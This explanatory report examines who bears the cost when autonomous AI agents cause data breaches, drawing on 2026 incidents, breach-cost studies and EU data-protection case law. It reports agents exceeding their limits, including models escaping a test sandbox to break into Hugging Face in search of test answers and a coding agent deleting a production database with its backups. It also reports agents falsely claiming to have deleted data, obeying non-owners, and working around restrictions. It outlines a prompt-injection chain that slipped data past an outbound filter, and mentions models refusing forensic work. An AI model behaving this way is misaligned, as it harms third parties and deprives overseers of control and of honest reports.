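# Who pays when an autonomous AI agent causes a data breach

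## How agents cause data breaches, and what the losses are

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal and takes actions towards it through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. A chatbot can explain how to correct an invoice, while an agent can open the billing system, correct the invoice and email the customer. To do this, the agent needs passwords, a mailbox and access to the customer database, and it can leak anything it can reach. A data breach is the unauthorised or accidental disclosure, access, loss, alteration or destruction of data. Examples include theft by a hacker and a file sent to the wrong address.

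In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, file storage and the power to run commands, then had twenty AI researchers try to break them over two weeks. Agents took orders from people who were not their owners and gave away sensitive information. Some reported deleting confidential material that was still there. The study looked for weaknesses in models from early 2026, so it does not show how often such failures occur. The false reports still matter for cost, because a company that trusts them will not look for the leak.

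Several parties can bear the losses from a breach. The developer builds the AI model on which the agent runs. The vendor, which may be the developer or a firm building on its model, sells the agent to a business. The deployer is the business or public body that uses the agent on its own systems or data. The people whose data the agent handles, such as the deployer's customers, patients or employees, can also bear losses. An insurer may have agreed to cover some of the losses of any of these companies. The roles overlap, and *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios) adds the cloud provider and the individual user to those who might share responsibility. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk, reports that over 80 per cent of deployments depend on three model providers.

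### Four kinds of case

Agents cause breaches in at least four ways. In deciding who pays, the main difference between them is whether the victim had a contract with the party whose agent caused the loss. If so, the contract determines who bears much of the loss; otherwise, the victim has only the general law and its own insurance.

In the simplest case, no outsider is involved and the agent misuses access that its deployer gave it. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, March 2026) reported that an engineer at Meta had followed faulty guidance from an internal agent and exposed sensitive company and user data to colleagues who weren't authorized to see it. The incident lasted about two hours. *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* (Mann) stressed that the agent had acted without approval. A court would have to decide how much of the fault lay in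 the agent's output and how much with the person who acted on it. Coding agents, which write and test software, also leak data. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reports that they had put more than 13,000 images into public code repositories, exposing customer records among other things. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding agent that could not find its configuration file, read all the PC's variables instead and leaked live passwords.

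In these cases the deployer usually has a contract with a vendor, and the people whose data leaked have some agreement with the deployer, as its customers or staff, but none with the vendor or the developer. They therefore seek compensation from the deployer, which relies on its vendor contract to recover its losses. A company that built the agent for itself can turn only to its insurer, which may not pay. The law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* that many cyber policies assume unauthorised access, while an agent may hold valid credentials from the start.

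An outsider can also turn a deployer's agent against it by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads and then follows. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, explained how researchers at the security firm Zenity did this to Agentforce, an agent that Salesforce sells to users of its customer database:

1. The attacker fills in a contact form on a company's public website and hides instructions in the text.
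2. The form enters the customer database as an ordinary sales lead.
3. The company's agent later processes the lead in the normal course of work and treats the hidden text as a command.
4. The agent looks up company names and deal sizes and sends them out inside the lookups a computer makes to find a web address, which got past Salesforce's filter on outgoing links.

The attack works without anyone at the company clicking on anything or the attacker logging in. Salesforce fixed the vulnerability on 18 August 2026. Poireault reports no actual theft by this method, though Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, found criminals developing tools for the same purpose. The deployer and the vendor have a contract with each other and may never find the attacker, so in practice they are left to argue over which of them pays. The deployer can say that the vendor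 left the vulnerability in its product, and the vendor can reply that the deployer gave the agent access to more data than it needed.

A developer's own agent can also break into an outside company's systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models it was evaluating were behind an intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models had escaped their test environment while pursuing the objective of a cybersecurity test, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*. Before it knew whose agent was responsible, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The agent also used an unsecured access point belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal (Fortune, 2026), so the test involved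 several businesses.

A victim in this position has no contract with the developer that covers the intrusion, so no contract limits what it can claim or promises it payment. Its own customers do have contracts with it, and may claim against it for a breach it did not start. WorkOS, which supplies login software to other companies, faced possible claims of this kind in autumn 2026. Its *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) traced unauthorised access to an internal tool to a security researcher whose agent had escaped its testing environment. The operator in that case was an individual rather than a developer, which affects how much money can be recovered, but the contractual position is the same.

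Finally, some agents cause breaches because their users want them to. An amateur hacker used AI to breach 14 companies with very simple prompts (Ahmed, 2026, *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*). Within three months, attackers had also adopted ARTEX, an AI tool that security staff use to test their own defences (Zorz, 2026, *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months*). The attacker has either accepted the supplier's terms of use or downloaded a free model and agreed to little more than a licence. The victim has no contract with the attacker or the supplier. The attacker is plainly liable but can seldom pay, so the developer is the obvious target for a claim, which would have to rest on the general law alone.

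Some real events are hard to classify. Axios reports that an Australian user asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. To make room for him, the agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed someone who already had a place. The user had sent the agent to someone else's system but did not ask it to break in.

### What a breach costs

A data breach can cause a company first-party loss, which is its own cost, and third-party loss, which is what it owes to others.

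| Loss | What the money goes on | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Forensic experts, audits, crisis management | First-party |
| Notification | Letters and calls to the people affected, dealings with regulators | First-party |
| Lost business | Downtime, departing customers, damage to reputation | First-party |
| Compensation | Damages or settlements for people and firms whose data leaked | Third-party |
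| Fines | Penalties owed to a regulator | Third-party |
| Legal costs | Advice on the company's own duties; defence against claims | First-party for advice, third-party for defence |

Insurers cover first-party and third-party losses under separate parts of a policy. The same cost can also change category when one company recovers it from another. A deployer's spending on investigators is a first-party loss, but if the deployer recovers that money from its vendor, the vendor has a third-party loss.

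The best-known estimate of the total cost of a breach comes from the Ponemon Institute, a research firm that has studied breach costs since 2005. IBM sponsors the research, analyses the results and publishes them. IBM (2026) put the global average at a record $4.99 million per breach, 12 per cent more than the year before, based on 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The US average was about $11.5 million, which *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (Claims Journal, 2026) attributes to higher business costs and regulatory fines.

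Most of this money never reaches a claimant or a regulator. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that detection and escalation (roughly, the investigation row above) and lost business made up 63 per cent of the cost. That is about $3.18 million, using the figures in SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), which leaves some $1.8 million for notification, help desks, credit monitoring, legal costs and fines. The average therefore mainly measures first-party loss, which the breached company bears unless a contract or an insurance policy shifts it to someone else. It also excludes losses that the people whose data leaked never recover.

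Breaches that companies identified and contained within 200 days cost an average of $4.32 million, compared with $5.65 million for those that took longer, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Part of that gap may exist because worse breaches take longer to clean up.

None of IBM's headline categories matches the breaches that agents cause. Its $6 million average for "AI-enabled" breaches covers attacks by criminals using AI, mostly deepfake impersonation and malware. A closer category is prompt injection against a company's own AI, which averaged $5.89 million. Neither category covers an agent that leaks data through access it was supposed to have, with no attacker involved.

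The $4.99 million figure should be treated with caution. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* acknowledges in its method notes that its sampling is not scientific, so no margin of error can be given for the results. Interviewees supply estimates rather than accounting records, and the researchers extrapolate the value of lost customers. That edition also left out very small and very large breaches, covering only those of between 2,960 and 113,620 records. IBM also sells security products, and one of the study's main findings is that companies using AI in their security work save almost $2 million a breach.

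An older study by Sasha Romanosky of the research institute RAND put the cost to a typical firm far lower, at around $200,000. Romanosky analysed more than 12,000 incidents from 2005 to 2015, as Anderson reported in *New Study Casts Doubt on Data Breach Cost Estimates*. The study counted only documented costs and left out lost customers and damage to the brand, according to eWeek. The companies in Ponemon's sample were also large, with a median of between 5,000 and 10,000 employees. These two differences probably explain much of the gap between $200,000 and several million dollars.

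Averages are a poor guide because breach losses are heavily skewed. In *Exaggeration per record*, the Cyentia Institute tested the common method of multiplying the number of records by an average cost per record. Even for breaches of the size that Ponemon studies, the estimate had about a 74 per cent chance of being wrong by 100 per cent or more. The institute prefers to report a median alongside an extreme value such as the 95th percentile. IBM's figure is perhaps best taken as a rough guide to a mid-sized breach at a large company. A small firm whose agent leaks a customer list should expect a much lower bill, and the study behind IBM's figure does not cover breaches of many millions of records.

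### How the money moves

If a clinic's booking agent emails a list of patients to a stranger, the first losses fall on the clinic, which pays investigators and sends out letters, and on the patients, whose records are now in someone else's hands. Regulators and courts then decide whether the clinic or anyone else owes a fine or damages. If the agent's vendor gave the clinic an indemnity, meaning a promise to cover specified losses, the clinic can pass on part of its bill, often only up to a liability cap, the most that one party can recover from the other. That cap does not bind the patients, because they never signed the contract. Insurance spreads the remaining loss across many clients through their premiums. The clinic pays the first part itself (the retention), and its insurer pays the rest up to the policy limit, if the policy covers this kind of event. The insurer may then try to recover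 what it paid from the vendor, a right known as subrogation. These steps can happen in a different order, since an insurer can pay for investigators long before any court has ruled.

The agent itself never pays. Software is not a legal person in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom, so nobody can sue it, and it cannot own property, sign a contract in its own right or take out insurance. An agent may be able to use a payment card, but the money belongs to a person or a company. Shapira and colleagues describe what their agents did, but accordingly reserve the word "responsibility" for human and institutional accountability. Making agents legal persons would achieve little by itself, because a patient who won a judgment against one could collect only what some company had put into its account.

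## Who bore the cost of the incidents of 2026

In several of the breaches that came to light in 2026, a developer or researcher was running the agent, and the organisations it broke into had no contract covering the loss. According to published accounts, the companies involved mostly paid for their own clean-up. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a large sum, but not to cover its losses.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

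After escaping their test environment in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI gave the dates in a later technical report:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity during the same kind of test. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal system offline. Testing resumes two days later. |
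| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agent it was. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its test with the intrusion, and it tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |

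Hugging Face found and stopped the intruder before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs two weeks before the break-in, and the company acknowledged in its report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. If Hugging Face sued, its lawyers would probably first cite those warning signs and OpenAI's acknowledgement.

The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live systems, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They seem to have reached little customer data. According to OpenAI's report, one agent copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one, and another read ten protected rows from a model evaluation dataset. On 16 July Hugging Face was still checking whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data, and it advised users to replace their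 access tokens as a precaution.

Even with so few records involved, Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire outside forensic specialists. Its disclosure did not give the cost of this work. Using its own AI agents probably reduced the cost, because they went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that Hugging Face said would usually take days. Anthropic's models had refused much of this work on safety grounds, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face instead ran an open Chinese model on its own machines. A smaller company without the hardware might have had to pay someone else to do the analysis.

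A better estimate exists for OpenAI's costs. Its staff said in August that they had spent 3 million GPU hours on the investigation (a GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour) and examined more than 7 billion logs. Three infrastructure experts valued the computing at between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the type of chip, and *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) suggested about $7 million as a safe estimate. That is 40 per cent more than the average IBM reports for an entire breach, and it excludes the cost of lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike and rebuilding OpenAI's systems. But OpenAI may have taken the computing from its existing research budget, in which case the investigation delayed research and required little extra cash.

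Other companies had smaller losses. OpenAI reported that its models had also used one account on each of four other services, one to relay traffic, one to store data and two that they only read. The agents used the Modal customer's application as a base for the attack, but did not compromise Modal's own platform. JFrog had to fix its software, which the agents had exploited to get out. Costs like these may amount to a few days of staff time, which is too little to justify a lawsuit, so the companies probably absorbed them.

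Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* explained that the computing power was meant to help Hugging Face's community build cyber defences. The computing power is hard to treat as compensation because it is worth 20 times IBM's average cost of a breach and would benefit many people who had lost nothing.

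By late July OpenAI had agreed to neither request. Delangue said on 31 July that the companies were having "good conversations", and Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, took him to be hinting that Hugging Face was too small to fight a leading AI developer in court. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that Delangue had also said publicly that he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI did help Hugging Face in July by contributing to its post-mortem and admitting it to a programme that supports security teams in using OpenAI's models for defence.

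Besides the expense, OpenAI had reason to resist paying $100 million because, as The Next Web pointed out, the payment would set a price for a kind of accident that is likely to happen again. The Next Web also described a disagreement about the cause. Delangue called the intrusion the first autonomous agent cyberattack, which suggests a new problem for the whole industry and makes a shared defence fund seem reasonable. Some security researchers blamed human error, saying OpenAI had failed to set up its test environment properly. The Next Web suggested that, on their view, OpenAI owed an apology rather than a fund. But in court, human error might strengthen the case for making OpenAI pay, because a badly configured test is much easier to call careless than an escape nobody could have foreseen.

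Hugging Face's case would also be imperfect. The agents used credentials that some of its users had left exposed on the internet, then exploited weaknesses in its own systems. OpenAI could argue that those users, Hugging Face and JFrog should each bear part of the loss. Hugging Face could answer that these weaknesses would have cost it nothing that week if OpenAI had contained its test.

Nvidia has since agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion, according to Law360's *Nvidia Buying Open-Source AI Firm Hugging Face For $12.9B*. The $100 million is less than 1 per cent of that price. A company normally keeps its legal claims when its owner changes, so Nvidia would gain control of any claim against OpenAI. OpenAI reportedly runs mostly on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia seems unlikely to want to sue such a large customer over a loss of this size.

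Public authorities have been more willing to act. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI, after joining other states in a letter demanding transparency. On 16 November California became the first state to sue over the cyberattacks. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused OpenAI of breaking consumer protection law and creating a public nuisance, and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Models' Attacks on Hugging Face, Other Companies* (Novak Jones, 2026). Civil penalties in a state's case normally go to public funds, so the suit could cost OpenAI a great deal without paying for any of Hugging Face's clean-up.

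### Breaches that developers found late

Hugging Face knew that somebody had broken in, but Anthropic discovered similar break-ins at three companies only by reviewing its own tests after that incident. Forlini reported that the review found three unrelated cases in which Anthropic's models had entered the companies' systems.

A victim that has not noticed a breach cannot seek compensation. It depends on the developer to investigate and admit what happened, even though the developer might then have to pay. Novak Jones wrote that AI companies have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

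An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. Until then, officials could not check the portal for damage from that agent or warn anyone whose records it might have reached. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

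Albanese later released 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments, but kept the review's findings private. According to Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks harm from AI, the recommendations include compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents and options for a new offence of "failure to prevent". These measures would make the next incident more expensive for a developer but would not reimburse the public for this one. Taxpayers presumably paid for the review as well.

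Anthropic's next disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), described unintended actions that its AI model, Claude, had taken on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

One of these cases involved a false tip, not a leak. In July a Claude model sent the tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The tip ended up in spam. The police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable". If an officer had followed up the tip, the city would have paid for the wasted work and might never have learned the cause.

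The US government's new AI task force responded on the day of Anthropic's report, warning developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm" or face unspecified consequences. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that, according to legal experts, existing cybersecurity and product liability laws might be too weak for the federal government to enforce this demand. A public agency that suffered only a small loss has little reason to test those laws.

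WorkOS, the login company that a security researcher's agent broke into, is in a more awkward position than these public bodies because it has customers of its own. According to Bot Mutiny, the agent took customer records from an internal sales tool, and WorkOS listed four gaps in its own security that had let the agent in. The list helps other companies protect themselves, but customers who want compensation can also use it to argue that WorkOS was careless, and the researcher can use it to argue for paying less.

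### When the agent belongs to the victim

All these organisations were harmed by an agent that someone else was running. A company whose own agent leaks data can try to blame the vendor or developer, but the company also chose the agent and decided what the agent could reach. US courts have given little guidance on how to divide the loss. Eastland found few precedents on who is responsible when an agent goes wrong, or on how careful developers have to be, and noted that the developer and the user both shape what a model does. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland it is still unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

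Meta's internal leak in March suggests one reason why precedents are scarce. A user whose details were briefly visible to Meta staff would struggle to prove a loss, and if Meta built the agent entirely itself, it had no vendor to pursue. The company could pay for the investigation and close the matter.

Poor security may also discourage deployers from bringing claims, because it gives their vendors an easy defence. IBM found that 92 per cent of AI-related breaches happened at organisations without basic access controls (cited in Mills, 2026, *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*).

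An agent can also cause an expensive breach without exposing data to anyone. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and all its backups in nine seconds, Mills reported. Unlike a leak, a deletion doesn't give strangers records to misuse, but the company has to rebuild what it can and keep its business going in the meantime. Customers who relied on the service may have claims of their own.

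Backups normally limit this kind of loss, because the company can restore yesterday's copy and lose only a day's work. Here the agent was able to delete the backups as well. A vendor could reasonably blame the agent's level of access, and PocketOS could blame the deletion itself, but a contract would at least govern their dispute. PocketOS could also show its losses more easily than a victim of a leak, since missing records and days of downtime leave clear evidence.

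### Who gets sued

In *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, Sellers (2026) examined 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits and found that the record so far consists largely of deepfakes and copyright suits, and that deployers rarely appear in it. Most copyright claims over AI target the companies that train models, so developers face these claims much more often than the businesses that use their products.

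Dividing the 249 lawsuits by the 713 incidents does not give the share of AI incidents that end in court, because one event can produce many lawsuits. Novak Jones mentions more than 30 against OpenAI over a single mass shooting. A copyright suit may also concern years of training rather than a particular incident. The study covers AI harm of every kind, and data breaches by agents are only a small and recent part.

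Three in four businesses had an AI failure in the past year, and fewer than half had a formal process for managing incidents, according to an October 2026 study by the standards body BSI that Mills summarised. BSI sells certification and so has an interest in such findings, and "failure" covers much more than breaches. Even so, deployers report trouble far more often than they appear in the study of lawsuits, where they are nearly absent.

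Part of the gap may come from how people label cases. If a clinic's agent leaks patient records, the patients' lawyers can bring an ordinary data breach claim without mentioning AI. Court documents that do mention AI are often vague about it. In *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of US federal court opinions, the largest category of technology, at almost 40 per cent, was "general AI", which covered systems that courts described as containing AI without specifying what kind. Anyone using such records to count lawsuits over agents would miss some.

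This is probably also partly a matter of timing, because businesses have only recently begun to give agents wide access to their data, and a dispute can take years to reach a judgment. Other disputes end in a private settlement or a credit on the vendor's next invoice and are never publicly counted.

Insurance specialists expect deployers to face more claims than have been recorded so far. *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*, in Risk & Insurance, describes deployers as legally responsible for a model's outputs but unable to see how the developer trained it. If the specialists are right, the small number of suits against deployers is a poor guide to what deployers will eventually have to pay. A business deciding how much to spend on controlling its agents would do better to consider what those agents can access than how many of its competitors have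 been sued.

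## What data-protection law requires, and of whom

When a company's agent leaks its customers' details, that company is usually the first to be held responsible under data-protection law. The law places most duties on whoever decides why and how to use people's data, which for customer data is nearly always the business the customers dealt with. If a shop's agent emails its customer file to a stranger, the shop must therefore deal with the regulator and answer its customers' claims, even if the fault lay in software it bought.

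Europe's main data-protection statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; European Union, 2016). The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU, with the same basic rules on compensation. Both cover only personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, so an agent that leaks source code or deal sizes may cause an expensive breach without breaking the GDPR.

### Controllers and processors

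Under Article 4, the party that decides the purposes and means of using personal data is the controller, and a party that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. *The European Union general data protection regulation*, a 2025 guide to the law, gives the example of a company that hires a survey firm to survey its customers, where the company is the controller and the firm is the processor. Similarly, a shop that buys a customer-service agent is the controller of its customers' data, and the agent's vendor is normally a processor. The developer whose model reads the customers' messages is usually a sub-processor, a processor that works for another processor.

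Article 28 allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of security, under a contract that binds them to the controller's documented instructions. A processor needs the controller's permission to bring in a sub-processor and remains fully liable to the controller for that firm's failures. If the developer's systems leak the shop's data, the shop can therefore pursue its vendor, although their contract may limit what the shop recovers.

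Regulators have so far agreed that an agent's autonomy does not change these roles. The Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) gives the fullest account in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). It treats an agent as a means of handling data, and the agent's degree of autonomy as a design decision for the controller. The Dutch regulator warned in February 2026 that organisations remain fully accountable for the risks of the agents they deploy, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026).

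The AEPD works out the role of each outside company by following the data:

| What the agent does | Role of the outside company |
|---|---|
| Looks up non-personal information, such as opening hours, without identifying a user | None under the GDPR |
| Sends personal data to a service that handles it for the deployer, such as a language model | Processor |
| Passes personal data to a business that has its own use for it, as when a clinic bills an insurer | Separate controller |
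| Runs entirely as a service that another company supplies | Processor |

In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) holds organisations responsible for agents that they "develop, deploy or integrate", which leaves room to pursue suppliers as well as deployers. It also lists the division of roles along the supply chain as an unresolved problem. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the ICO published these views in January 2026 as early thinking, not formal guidance. The security newsletter secureagentics quotes the ICO as accepting that making end users responsible for governance "is unlikely to be workable in all cases". Suppliers may face heavier duties as a result, but this statement does not currently give deployers a defence.

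*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) goes further than the regulators. It argues that a controller who installs a system able to choose its own purposes cannot separate the system's actions from the decision to install it, and so has no basis for denying liability. Its examples are Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 and the action that several regulators took against Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs of faces. These are good evidence that autonomy is no excuse, but they don't settle how a deployer and its supplier should share the blame, because OpenAI and Clearview had both built their own systems. The conclusion is also too strong for claims by individuals, because the GDPR exempts a controller from liability if it proves that it was not responsible in any way.

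### When a vendor or developer becomes a controller

Under Article 28(10), a processor that decides for itself why and how to use the data becomes a controller for that use. An agent vendor is most likely to become a controller by keeping customers' conversations and training its own models on them. If those copies leak, the vendor is directly responsible for them. The shop may still have to explain why it let the vendor keep the conversations, since the AEPD expects controllers to check a supplier's terms for this kind of reuse.

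Several technology companies had planned to train models on private messages that their users' agents could read, according to the *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) from Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The commission told them that this would break the GDPR and obtained their commitments not to do it. Many of these users are private individuals, and the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity. If someone's personal AI agent leaks a friend's messages, the friend may have no deployer to pursue, which makes the vendor the more obvious target.

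The duties of a developer whose agent takes data from a stranger are much less clear. OpenAI was not acting for Hugging Face when its models copied rows from Hugging Face's datasets in July 2026, so it cannot have been a processor. If any of those rows described identifiable people, OpenAI's duties would depend on whether it was a controller, which is hard to say because nobody at OpenAI had asked the models to collect the data.

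The closest decision of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) is *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (C-683/21), from December 2023. Lithuania's public health centre had asked a company to develop a Covid-19 app but never completed the purchase, and the app reached the public without the centre's formal approval. The court held that the centre could be a controller if it had helped to decide the app's purposes and means, even though it had handled no data itself, unless it had expressly objected before the app's release.

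By analogy, a developer need not have approved everything its agent did. But the health centre at least wanted an app that would collect people's data, while OpenAI wanted a test that stayed inside a closed environment. A court could reasonably decide that OpenAI determined only the purpose of the test.

Web scraping, the automated copying of material from websites, offers another comparison. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from the board that brings together EU regulators, covers companies that scrape data to train AI and leaves the roles of everyone involved to be decided case by case. The comparison is weak for an agent that escapes, because a company that scrapes the web intends to gather data. It becomes stronger once the developer discovers what its agent has taken and decides whether to store, study or delete it. Because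 the developer is making those decisions itself, it would probably be a controller at least for them.

### Proving that security was good enough

Article 32 requires controllers and processors to have security appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art and the cost. The leading decision on what happens after a breach is the CJEU's *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), case C-340/21. Hackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's tax agency and published data on more than 6 million people. Several hundred of them sued. The woman whose claim reached the CJEU sought about €510 for her fear that someone might misuse her data or even kidnap her.

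The tax agency argued that it had taken proper precautions and that outsiders had committed the attack. The court's answers gave something to each side:

- A breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, because the GDPR aims to reduce the risk of breaches and does not claim to eliminate it.
- The controller has to prove that its security was appropriate. The person claiming does not have to prove that it was poor.
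- A national court must examine what the measures were and how they worked in practice. It cannot simply accept an expert's report.
- An attack by outsiders does not automatically excuse the controller. It can escape liability by proving that no failure of its own caused the harm.

These rules apply to prompt injection with little adjustment, because here too an outsider has attacked the controller's system. A shop would have to produce evidence about its agent, such as a record of what the agent could reach and the results of any tests with hostile messages. The ICO cites connecting an agent to databases it does not need as an example of poor design. The AEPD recommends a "rule of 2", under which an agent without human oversight should not combine all three of untrusted input, access to sensitive data and the power to act on its own. A shop that ignored this advice would not automatically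 lose, but its lawyers would have to explain why it had done so.

The burden of proof matters a great deal because an agent's actions are difficult to reconstruct afterwards. The AEPD notes that an agent can respond to the same input by taking different steps each time. If the shop kept no logs, it may be unable to show what went wrong, and that uncertainty counts against it. IBM's finding that most organisations with AI-related breaches lacked basic access controls suggests that many would struggle to meet this burden.

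Where no outsider is involved, the closest case is *MediaMarktSaturn* (C-687/21), from January 2024. Staff at a German electronics shop handed one customer's paperwork, including bank details, to another customer and got it back within half an hour. The CJEU held that the mistake alone did not prove the shop's security inadequate. An agent that emails a file to the wrong person makes much the same mistake, but applying the case to it requires an analogy between software and an employee. Unlike an employee, an agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anybody notices, which may count against the deployer.

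### Blaming the agent, or the vendor

A deployer might accept that its security failed but argue that the agent did not follow instructions. A German legal database company made a similar argument about its staff in *juris* (C-741/21), decided in April 2024. The company had kept sending advertising to a lawyer who had told it to stop, and said that someone had not followed its procedures. The CJEU held that a controller must make sure that people acting under its authority follow its instructions, and cannot escape liability merely by pointing to a failure by one of them.

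The *juris* ruling concerns people, not AI agents, but the analogy is strong. If a company must pay when an employee ignores its rules, it would be odd for it to pay nothing when software it chose and configured does the same. The GDPR excuses a controller only if it is not "in any way" responsible. Choosing the vendor and granting the agent access would probably defeat that excuse in most cases, even though a deployer can train and discipline its staff but cannot inspect or retrain a vendor's model.

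The Lithuanian app case also held that a regulator may fine a controller for what a processor does on its behalf, even if the controller did nothing itself. The regulator may not do so if the processor acted for its own purposes, departed from the arrangements the controller had set, or acted in a way the controller could not reasonably have consented to.

Applying those exceptions to a vendor's agent again requires an analogy, since the court had in mind a company that chooses to act independently. Suppose the shop told the agent only to "resolve customer complaints", and the agent sent one customer another's order history to settle an argument. The vendor could say the agent was doing the job it had been given. The shop would have a better chance of showing that the agent had gone outside the agreed arrangements if it had forbidden the agent in writing to send order histories. Vague instructions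 therefore make it harder for a deployer to shift blame to the vendor.

### Reporting the breach

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a controller must tell the regulator about a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under Article 34, it must also tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high. A processor need only tell the controller, also without undue delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the regulator only for high-risk breaches.

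Suppose the vendor notices at noon on Monday that its agent has sent out the shop's customer file, and tells the shop at noon on Tuesday. EU regulators generally treat the shop as aware from the moment the vendor informs it, so its 72 hours run until noon on Friday. The shop has to notify the regulator and, if the file contained something like bank details, its customers. It pays for both, and for answering the calls that follow. The vendor has met its own duty to notify by sending the shop one message, provided a day's wait was not undue delay.

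The same allocation applies when the agent belongs to an attacker. *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Spain's regulator, the AEPD, announced that it had received its first notification of a breach carried out with an AI agent. The agent had logged in to an organisation's application, found a flaw, altered personal data and opened invoices. The attacked organisation reported the breach itself. Francisco Pérez Bes of the AEPD cautioned that an attacker's use of a particular model does not mean its provider built the tool for malicious use. He also wanted organisations to cover AI-assisted attacks explicitly in their risk analyses. Future claimants could check whether an organisation's analysis did so.

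It is unclear who must report the breach when a developer's own agent breaks into another business. In *When AI Becomes The Hacker* (2026), written after the Hugging Face intrusion, the lawyer Colin Zick asked whether the company behind the AI is responsible for notification and found no clear answer. The GDPR places the duty on the controller of the breached data, which would be the victim. It does not expressly require an intruder to tell its victim, and a victim that has not noticed the breach faces no deadline. If the developer counts as a controller of the data its agent took, it may have duties towards the people whose data was taken, but whether it counts as one is unsettled.

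### What the people affected can claim

Article 82 of the GDPR gives anyone who suffers damage from an infringement a right to compensation, including for distress. In *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21, May 2023), a man sought €1,000 because Austria's postal service had guessed at his political sympathies without his consent. The CJEU held that he had to show actual damage, not just an infringement, but that the damage did not have to reach any threshold of seriousness.

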